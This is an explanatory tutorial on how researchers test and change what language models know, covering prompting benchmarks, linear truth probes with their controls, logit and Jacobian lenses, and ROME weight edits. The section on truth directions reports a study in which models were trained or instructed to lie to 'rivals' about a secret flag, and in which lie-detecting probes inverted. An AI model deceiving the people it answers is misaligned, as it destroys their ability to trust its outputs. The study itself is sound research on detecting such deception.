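# Prompting, probing and editing: inspecting and changing what a language model knows

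## What it means for a language model to hold a fact, and three ways to reach it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a good model rates "Paris" as by far the most likely continuation, and people say that the model knows where the tower stands. Researchers have three families of methods for checking such a claim or changing the fact the model holds. Prompting works on the text given to the model, probing on the numbers the model computes as it processes that text, and model editing, in its best-known form, on the weights, which are the numbers set during training.

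The running example below is an edit meant to make a model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome instead of Paris. Meng and colleagues made this edit famous in 2022. The altered network completed a sentence about the tower's location with "Rome". Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Anyone attempting such a change needs to find out whether the model holds the original fact, whether it uses that fact, how to replace it, and whether the replacement worked.

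### From a sentence to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two components that add to every vector. The first component, attention, brings in information from other tokens. In GPT-type models it draws only on earlier tokens, so the vector at "of" can use information from "Eiffel" and "Tower", but not the reverse. The second component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer), is a small neural network that processes each token's vector separately.

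The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as a sum, leaving out some normalising steps:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a$ and $m$ are what attention and the MLP add. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token, "of", into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. For example, "Paris" might get 0.70 and "Rome" 0.02, while the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again.

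The word "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the network has to supply it. Geva and colleagues traced how this happens in GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), using for each model about 1,200 queries that it already answered correctly. They cut the attention links between chosen tokens and measured how much the probability of the predicted answer fell. Cutting the links from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 60%. Cutting the links from the last token to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers.

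From this and related experiments, they reconstructed how the models recall a fact. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at its last token (here "Tower"). When the researchers converted the hidden state for "Iron Man" back into vocabulary scores, the top tokens included "Marvel", "suit" and "Stark". Meanwhile, information about the relation, "is in the city of", moves to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, then extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. Extraction worked this way in about 70% of predictions. This route is well documented but probably not the only one, because it leaves out about 30% of predictions and both models are small and old by present standards.

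### Facts from training and facts from the text

Most of this research writes facts as fact triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Cao, Lin and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, that the format comes from structured knowledge bases. It is convenient for editing because an edit amounts to replacing the object. But the triple doesn't specify which other answers should change if the tower's location does, such as the language its ticket sellers speak or the river nearest to it.

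A language model can get a fact from its training or from the text it is given. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of each. A model learns from training that bananas are fruits, and it learns from the sentence "I poured out the bottle" that the bottle is empty. We call the first kind stored knowledge, which is in the model's weights and persists between conversations, and the second contextual knowledge, which lasts only as long as the text is in the model's input.

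Chalmers draws a similar line using the older philosophical distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because they hold it even when asleep, while a judgment they are making now is occurrent. Chalmers places a neural network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. But a stored fact must also pass through the hidden states before it can affect an answer, so finding "Paris" in a hidden state does not by itself show whether it came from training or from the previous sentence.

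The two sources can also disagree, and the model does not always follow the text. Hernandez and colleagues show a model a passage about Anita's law office, and the model goes on to describe Anita as a nurse. Likewise, a model may still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris after someone tells it that the tower is in Rome.

### Three places to read a fact or change it

A prompt is the text given to a model, and it can be used to query the model for a fact or to supply one. Supplying a new fact this way is an in-context edit, which lasts only as long as the prompt does. A probe is a small classifier or other readout, separate from the model, that predicts some piece of information from hidden states, such as whether the sentence is true. A weight edit is a lasting change to the model's parameters meant to alter a chosen fact. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, does this by adding a rank-one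 matrix, built from two vectors, to an MLP weight matrix. An activation edit changes hidden states while the model runs, without changing the weights.

| Place | Reading a fact | Changing a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | Have the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | Put "The Eiffel Tower now stands in Rome" ahead of the question |
| Hidden states | Train a probe to separate true from false statements about landmarks | Add a vector to the hidden state at "Tower" during the run |
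| Weights | Look for subject–attribute pairs in the parameters of attention heads, as Geva and colleagues did | Apply ROME to an MLP matrix so that "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Rome" |

The names of the families don't fit this grid well. Prompting fills both cells of its row, and a probe can also be used for editing. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read which tiles were on which squares. They then altered the activations so that a square with a black tile read as white, and the network's moves changed to suit the altered board.

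Researchers use these terms inconsistently, which can mislead readers. Cao and colleagues use "knowledge probing" both for asking questions in text and for applying classifiers to hidden states, so a paper with "probing" in its title may not examine hidden states at all. Hernandez and colleagues discuss prompt design under the heading of editing.

### When does a model know something?

Under the simplest test, which Petroni and colleagues proposed in 2019, a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared research practice with definitions from epistemology and found that much of the later work follows this protocol. But a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". A single correct answer could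 also be a lucky guess.

Repeating a question is a less useful test of what a model knows than one would hope. In a pilot for *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts and added misleading context. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In the milder main tests, other agents in the conversation pushed or hinted at a wrong answer. Accuracy then fell by 23 to 29 points, depending on the model, for facts whose related questions the model answered poorly, and by 11 to 19 points for facts whose related questions it answered well. Related knowledge seems to make an answer more stable. But a model built to read documents should sometimes let the text override its memory, so changing its answer under pressure is weak evidence that it never held the fact.

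A stricter test asks for consistent answers across related questions. Fierro and colleagues make it precise in their formal version of one philosophical account, on which knowledge is true belief within a coherent system:

- the model gives the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives;
- it also believes everything that follows logically from the statement;
- it believes nothing that implies the statement is false.

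They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with "Platypuses are mammals". The model answered that this is true and that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the strict definition, then, the model does not know the fact. It does know it if knowledge is justified true belief, since it could explain its answer step by step, or if knowledge is belief that mostly leads to correct predictions on relevant matters. The strict verdict seems harsh, because many people would say that mammals don't lay eggs and mean it as a rule with exceptions. Nor can anyone check everything that follows from a fact, so in practice the tester checks a sample, and the verdict depends on which implications are in it.

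Fierro and colleagues consider two further definitions. The first treats knowledge as a notion that can't be explained in simpler terms, which for a model amounts to having the fact in some internal store. The second requires that the belief arise purely from aiming at the truth. In their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, the second definition had the broadest support, but nobody yet knows how to test it in a model. When asked whether today's language models know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. Some of that gap is surely due to differences in what the two groups mean by "know".

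The evidence for consistency is stronger in newer models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They put each case to the model in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and some for a decision, and used part of the answers to infer a single number meant to represent the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, that number ranked the held-out answers with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. Weaker models did much worse. The cases involve judgment under uncertainty, so the result applies to stored facts only by analogy. A model that consistently pretended the tower was in Rome would also pass a purely behavioural test.

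That last gap is a reason to look inside. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that behaviour alone would ever reveal stable beliefs in these systems, partly because the usual methods for people rely on bets, and a model has no evident use for the winnings. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that doubt for the best models. Herrmann and Levinstein's positive proposal does not depend on it, though. They set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for an internal state to count as belief-like:

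- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from the state is mostly true on matters where the model should be right.
- **Coherence:** the readings fit together logically and survive rewording.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Much probing work has relied on accuracy alone. Accuracy shows that a fact is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from hidden states, whether or not the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein retested published truth probes after adding negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up a feature that matched truth in the original data but not in the negated sentences. Other features the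 probes might have picked up, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online, are harder to remove.

Training labels bring a separate problem, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map shows that the sentence is false, but not whether the model treats it as false. A probe trained on labels based on the map may therefore miss the beliefs the model has wrong. Coherence alone does not show that the decodable state represents truth either, because a state that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can also pass a coherence test.

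The remaining test is for causal use. Researchers change the internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. Herrmann and Levinstein cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who asked a model whether statements were true and changed its hidden states from the supposed code for "true" to the one for "false", or the reverse. If the answers systematically get worse, the model was relying on that code.

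Such evidence is better than decoding alone, but still incomplete. For grammar, the right prediction is obvious, since changing a plural subject to a singular one should make "is" more likely than "are". The right prediction is much less obvious for beliefs, because honest and deceptive systems both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently. An output effect can also be too crude to mean anything. A vector that raised the probability of "Rome" in every sentence would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but would carry no information about the tower. Chalmers reports that philosophers of mind increasingly consider both what a state carries information about and what the system does with that information.

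### Three separate lines of work

Probes on the layers of neural networks go back at least to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Testing for facts with fill-in sentences became popular with Petroni and colleagues in 2019, and studies of how to edit facts followed from about 2020. In 2023, Cao and colleagues criticized the research because each study covered only one stage in the life of a model's knowledge, and there was no unified view.

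The separation between the three lines of work shows in how they measure knowledge. Fierro and colleagues point out that editing studies usually count a fact as "known" if the model gives a single correct answer, but judge an edit by whether it holds across paraphrases, so they hold the new fact to a stricter standard than the old one. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues at MIT proposed linking the three lines with REMEDI, a method that uses one learned encoding of a fact both to read hidden states and to change them.

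## Asking the model with prompts

The most direct way to find out whether a model places the Eiffel Tower in Paris is to ask it. This requires no access to weights or hidden states, so it also works on closed commercial models. But the answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on what the model has stored, and a model can guess.

### Running the test

A tester begins with a query, either a question or a sentence with the answer missing. For GPT-type models, the missing word has to come last. BERT, a Google model from 2018 that much of the early research used, can fill in a missing word anywhere in a sentence.

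The tester then writes other versions of the query with the same meaning. This takes care, because a small change can turn the query into a different question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and threw out any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They also removed paraphrases whose meaning had changed, using GPT-4.1-mini and a separate classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another.

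The experimenter must also decide which answers to accept. A model may continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "the", which is neither right nor wrong. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) therefore restricts the model's answers to objects that occur with the relation, such as a list of cities. This makes the test easier but limits what it can detect, because it cannot reveal that a model favours London if London is not on the list.

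Finally, the tester scores the result. They can either let the model write an answer and grade it as right, wrong or not attempted, or compare the probabilities of the candidates, which requires a model that reports them. Multiplying token probabilities penalises names with more tokens, so a common correction is to take the geometric mean instead.

For two competing answers, the probabilities give an answer margin, the difference between their log-probabilities:

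$$m(q) = \log P(\text{Paris} \mid q) - \log P(\text{Rome} \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the query. The margin is positive if the model favours Paris and negative if it favours Rome, and $e^{m}$ is Paris's probability divided by Rome's. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists enough of BERT's log-probabilities to work out some real margins. For the place where the composer Adolphe Adam died, Paris gets −0.5 and London −3.5. The margin is 3.0, so Paris is about 20 times as likely. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, Rome and Florence both get −1.8. Florence is correct, but Rome is listed first, so a test that scores only the top answer marks the model wrong even though the two are practically tied.

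The table applies the margin to the Eiffel Tower, with invented probabilities.

| Wording | P(Paris) | P(Rome) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | 0.70 | 0.02 | 3.56 |
| The Eiffel Tower is located in | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| The city where the Eiffel Tower stands is | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to go to | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| Gustave Eiffel's iron tower stands in the city of | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.41 |

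A tester who tried only the last wording would conclude that the model puts the tower in Rome. Paris is the top answer for four of the five wordings, and the average margin over all five is 1.81. The margin also shows changes that a right-or-wrong score misses. If an attempted edit reduced the first margin from 3.56 to 0.5, the top answer would still be Paris, but the edit would clearly have had an effect.

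However, a margin compares only two answers. When BERT completes "Hamburg Airport is named after", its top guess is "Hess" at −7.0, with "Hamburg" at −7.5. Each has a probability of 0.1% or less, so the difference between them means very little.

### LAMA, ParaRel and the lower bound

Petroni and colleagues turned this kind of query into a benchmark called LAMA (Language Model Analysis). Its largest part has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, covering 41 relations. They wrote one sentence template per relation, kept only facts whose object is a single token, and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens. The larger version of BERT ranked the correct object first for 32.3% of the facts. It did better on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5%) than on relations with several correct objects (24.3%). A baseline that always named the most common object for the relation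 scored 22.0%.

Petroni and colleagues argued that such a score is a lower bound on what the model knows. They had found that other templates sometimes did better, so a failure might only mean that the template was poor. But the score is a lower bound only if every success reflects a stored fact, and the baseline scored 22% without any information about the subject. A model may also guess that someone with an Italian name was born in Rome. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned only which words tend to occur together.

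Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to measure how much the template matters. It has 328 templates for 38 relations, and they measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has a single correct object. For each fact, they compared every pair of wordings and counted how often the model gave the same answer to both. In the invented example above, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so consistency is 60%. The larger BERT scored 61.1%, with a range from 92% for "capital of" to 44% for "owned by". Depending on the wording, it gave the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw as Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg.

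With LAMA's original templates, the same model got 48.1% of these facts right. It got 29.5% right under every wording and more than twice as many, 65.7%, under at least one. The 65.7% figure surely overstates the number of stored facts, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to pick the right city from a limited list. The 29.5% figure may understate it, because one oddly worded prompt is enough to disqualify a fact.

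Consistency alone is not enough either. Always naming the most common object is perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. When Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT to give matching answers without continuing its usual language training, its consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but its accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

### Newer models

Later models are much better at answering questions, but wording still matters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the earlier evidence, including a 45-percentage-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

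Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family from 2025, on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They always took the model's most likely output, so random sampling could not explain any differences. Rewording the questions typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points. But on up to 23% of questions, the verdict (right or wrong) for the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting verdicts. The average changes little because questions that go from right to wrong offset those that go from wrong to right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell by only 2.3 points, but its verdict changed on 21.8% of them.

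These figures measure contradiction only approximately. On the factual questions, a model counts as conflicting if it answers under one wording and declines to answer under another, but it counts as agreeing with itself if it gives two different wrong answers.

Changing the subject's name alone can flip a model's answer, as in the last row of the invented table. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 13 models and found flips in every class, including strong proprietary models. Alternative names and abbreviations caused more flips than spelling changes did. A test of the Eiffel Tower edit should therefore vary the tower's name as well as the rest of the sentence.

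There is less evidence on how wording affects answers from the most recent models. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) gave several models each of 270 prompts ten times, with identical wording. GPT 5.5 gave consistent answers to 97.0% of the prompts and Claude 4.7 to 92.2%. These figures reflect variation between runs, which a tester has to separate from the effect of wording. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on H5N1* (2026) varied the wording of 15 questions about bird flu and found highly consistent answers overall, though less so for some phrasings. But it measured how similar the answers were as texts, not whether they were correct, so two sentences that differ only in "Paris" and "Rome" could score as very similar. Neither study shows how often rewording turns a correct answer about a single fact into a wrong one.

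### Prompts tuned on other facts

One remedy for this sensitivity to wording is to search for the best wording automatically. Several groups did this for LAMA, using a separate set of training facts. AutoPrompt, the best-known early method, picked the words that made the correct answers most likely. This produced odd prompts, such as one for a person's country of citizenship that includes the phrase "badminton pieces internationally representing".

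Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Since tokens become vectors anyway, one can feed the model vectors that correspond to no token at all. Their method, OptiPrompt, places a few such vectors around the subject and the blank. It then adjusts them by gradient descent, leaving the model's own weights alone, to minimise

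$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

where $D_r$ is the set of training facts for relation $r$, and $t_r(s)$ is the tuned prompt with subject $s$ filled in. On LAMA, the smaller BERT scored 31.1% with hand-written prompts, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt, a gain of 6.4 points over the previous best.

None of the training facts appear in LAMA, but the two sets share regularities that help in guessing answers. In the "continent" relation, the answer is Antarctica 72% of the time. Zhong and colleagues fitted a simple word-counting classifier to the training facts, with no language model involved, and it got 24.6% of LAMA right. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. A higher LAMA score after training on these facts therefore may not mean that BERT stores more facts than anyone had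 realised.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether tuned prompts exploit such patterns by running OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's design but random weights. The network had stored no facts, yet the tuned prompts still got about 20% of the answers right, mostly by making it output the most common object. AutoPrompt got none right. It did better when only the network's input vectors were random, so it too can pick up answers from the facts used to tune its prompts.

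Zhong and colleagues also split LAMA into about 10,500 easy facts and about 23,500 hard ones. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three models fitted only to the training facts could predict it. OptiPrompt scored 75.6% on the easy facts and 33.0% on the hard ones, compared with 41.5% and 24.3% for hand-written prompts. The improvement on the hard facts suggests that tuning helps BERT recall facts it has stored, but Zhong and colleagues point out that some other pattern in the training facts might predict the hard ones too.

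A tuned prompt is therefore partly a probe. OptiPrompt fits five vectors of 768 numbers each, or 3,840 numbers per relation, to labelled examples, so its score reflects both what the model has stored and what was learned from the examples. Zhong and colleagues took the idea for their controls from research on probes, which has the same problem. Unlike a probe, a tuned prompt uses the whole model and takes the answer from its output.

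An earlier method, which tuned prompts by choosing among ordinary paraphrases, changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a". With the extra word, BERT answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that one prompt brings out stored facts better than another, unless the tester also runs a control.

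### Comparing answers with the training data

All of these tests have to infer what a model learned from its answers. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, could also check the training data because they used OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. They wrote four-option questions about people, places and concepts in that corpus, and used questions about events after March 2025 to test facts the models could not have seen. Sorting the answers by whether the fact was seen and whether the answer was right gives four cases, including seen facts the model gets wrong and unseen facts it gets right.

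On seen material, accuracy was 70% to 76% for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and 80% to 83% for the largest, with 32 billion. On unseen material, it was about 33% and 44%, where guessing would give 25%. Part of this gap is an artefact of how the unseen questions were filtered. Ye and colleagues removed every one that any of the three models got right when asked without answer options, to keep out anything the models might have known already. When they put those questions back, the largest model got 60.5% of the questions about current events right, although its score on a set of news quiz questions stayed near 42%. The 60.5% is surprisingly high for events that took place after training, but some of the answers probably follow from older knowledge, and some of the wrong options may be easy to rule out.

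A single occurrence of a name in the corpus helped, but not reliably. The smallest model was right 53.6% of the time and the largest 68.2% for names that occur exactly once, compared with 86.5% and 92.2% for common names. The counts rely on exact string matching, so some of the rare names may appear in the corpus in another form.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models encode rare facts well but fail to express them, and they compare a probe score of 84% with the smallest model's accuracy of 54%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 84% is the average score that a classifier on the hidden states gave to correct answers, not the share of questions it got right. A classifier that scored every answer 0.84 would get the same average. On the unfiltered questions about current events, which the model had never seen, the average was still 81%, so a high score doesn't by itself show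 that the model stored the fact in training.

Asking the model to check its own answer is also unreliable. The largest model judged its answers correctly 84% of the time on seen academic material, but only 53% to 55% of the time on the filtered unseen questions. The smallest model judged its answers correctly only 28% of the time on the academic questions, although most of those answers were right.

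### Right and wrong answers

If a model answers "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, it may have stored the fact, or it may favour Paris whenever a sentence mentions a tower and a city. A simple control is to put an invented name, such as "the Velmont Tower", into the same sentences. If the model still prefers Paris to Rome by the same margin, the original result isn't evidence that it stored a fact about the Eiffel Tower. If the margin disappears for the invented tower but remains for the real one across different wordings and names, the evidence for a stored fact is much stronger. Even then, the test doesn't show where in the network the fact is stored, or whether the model would use it to plan a trip.

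A wrong answer is harder to interpret than a correct one. The model may never have learned the fact, or the wording of the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Text earlier in the prompt may have supplied a different answer, or training may have taught the model to give a different answer even though its hidden states still favour the correct one. Trying more paraphrases can show that the wording was the problem, but it can't show that a model holds the fact if the model consistently outputs something else.

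## Reading hidden states with probes

A model that keeps answering "Rome" may still encode "Paris" in its hidden states, where a probe can look for it. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and compares it with a threshold. Newer methods turn a hidden state into a list of words or a descriptive paragraph. Unlike prompting, all of these methods need access to the model's internals.

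### Training a linear probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's hidden states separate true statements about places from false ones. They write a few hundred or a few thousand short statements, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome" and "The Colosseum is in Madrid", and label the true ones 1 and the false ones 0. Each landmark and each city should appear in as many true statements as false ones. The tester leaves the Eiffel Tower out of this set because they will test the probe on it later.

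The tester then runs the model on every statement and saves one hidden state from each run. This state usually comes from the last token of the statement, because at "Colosseum" the model has not yet processed the city. The best layer is hard to predict, so testers often fit a separate probe at each layer.

For a hidden state $h$, logistic regression gives the probability that the statement is true:

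$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of statement $i$. The last term penalises large weights. It matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers. With fewer statements than numbers, some choice of weights will almost always separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random.

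The difference of class means is simpler. The tester averages the hidden states of the true statements, subtracts the average for the false ones, and uses the result as the weights:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. Then $w$ is (2, 0), the two averages score 8 and 4, and the threshold halfway between them is 6. If "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has the hidden state (3.5, 2), it scores 7, so the probe classifies it as true.

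A common measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

The test statements should differ from the training statements in topic and form. A probe trained on statements about cities could be tested on statements about animals or chemical elements, and one trained on affirmative statements could be tested on negated ones. Splitting a single list at random is a much weaker test because both halves share the same templates and many of the same words.

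### Controls for a misleading score

A probe can learn the task from its training labels instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for this in probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them well only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

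For landmarks, the tester could give each pair of landmark and city a random label, train a probe on those labels, and test it on new sentences about the same pairs. If it does nearly as well as a probe trained on the real labels, the accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. This control matters most when the test repeats subjects from training, because memorised labels don't help a probe with new subjects.

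A probe can also pick up cues in the text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's experiment, probes that had looked accurate failed when "not" was added to the statements. Testers can include negated sentences, and they can also train a simple classifier on the words alone, as Zhong and colleagues did for prompts. If this classifier predicts the labels as well as the probe does, the statements are too easy to show whether the probe detects anything beyond the wording.

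Picking the layer with the best score can also inflate a probe's result. In a test with 50 statements, half of them true, a useless probe is right 50% of the time on average, but the best of 40 independent useless probes would be right about 65% of the time. Probes at neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. The tester should choose the layer on a separate validation set or report the scores for all layers.

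### Truth directions and a probe that ranked everything backwards

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark applied this approach to lists of simple true and false statements, including some about which country a city is in. When they plotted the hidden states of Llama models, the true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained on one list also worked on others, and the difference of means transferred about as well as more elaborate probes. Results like these suggested that models have a truth direction, a single direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate.

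Researchers have since proposed truth probes as lie detectors, and some have found AUCs below 0.5 on models that deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples for the probe can cause this, so an AUC below 0.5 is not enough to conclude that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

In the experiment, the system prompt, which contains instructions that precede the conversation, gives the value of a secret access flag, either 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag, and specifies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The letters change on every trial. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, to train models to tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. Other models received only an instruction to deceive rivals.

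Jayabahu then trained logistic-regression probes to read the true value from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. One probe was trained only on ally trials and another on both ally and rival trials. The table gives their AUCs at the final layer on about 150 held-out rival trials.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
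| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, but gave rivals one constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, but gave rivals one constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

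This happens because the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same on an ally trial, so training a probe for the truth and training one for the prescribed answer are the same calculation on the same data. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap of the training labels perfect aliasing. On a rival trial the two labels are opposite, so the probe's AUC for truth and its AUC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1, and an AUC of 0.006 for truth is the same finding as 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

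The overlap can produce an inverted result, but it doesn't always. The probes for the two models with constant answers stayed well above 0.5. In the inverting models that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, even the ally-only probe ranked the truth perfectly at some earlier layers and inverted only at later ones. Jayabahu compares this with a 2024 finding by Bürger and colleagues that truth probes trained only on affirmative sentences learned a direction that mixed truth with a feature that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Adding negated sentences to the training set separated the two.

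The scores of 1.000 need some caution because the prompt states the flag, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In a harder version, Gemma-2-9B had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated flag was readable by layer 4. That delay is good evidence against simple copying, although no model deceived reliably in this version. The mixed training set also had 700 examples rather than roughly 350, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Building such a set requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model they have not yet caught deceiving.

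Jayabahu's second finding is that retraining a probe can change its scores in a way that looks like a change in the model, which matters to anyone comparing a model before and after an edit. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about rivals and trained a new ally-only probe for each. The AUCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained once under a reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. Under one instruction, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but on the rival trials the retrained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the single probe had an AUC of 0.986.

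Keeping one probe fixed is not always better than retraining it. A probe trained on stated flags fell to 0.282 in the queue version, where retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results for both fixed and retrained probes. All these results come from one artificial game with single-letter answers, but the argument about the labels applies to any probe trained on yes-or-no questions where the truth and the expected answer coincide, such as ordinary questions about landmarks.

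### Lenses

A linear probe needs labelled examples for each property it reads. Lenses need none, because they use the part of the model that already turns vectors into words. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and treats it as though it came from the last one:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

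Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which produces the vocabulary scores, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The "Iron Man" readout of Geva and colleagues uses the same idea. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, an assumption that works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A small change to a hidden state at token $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden states at $t$ and later tokens. A Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the final state changes per unit of change in each number of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

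$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

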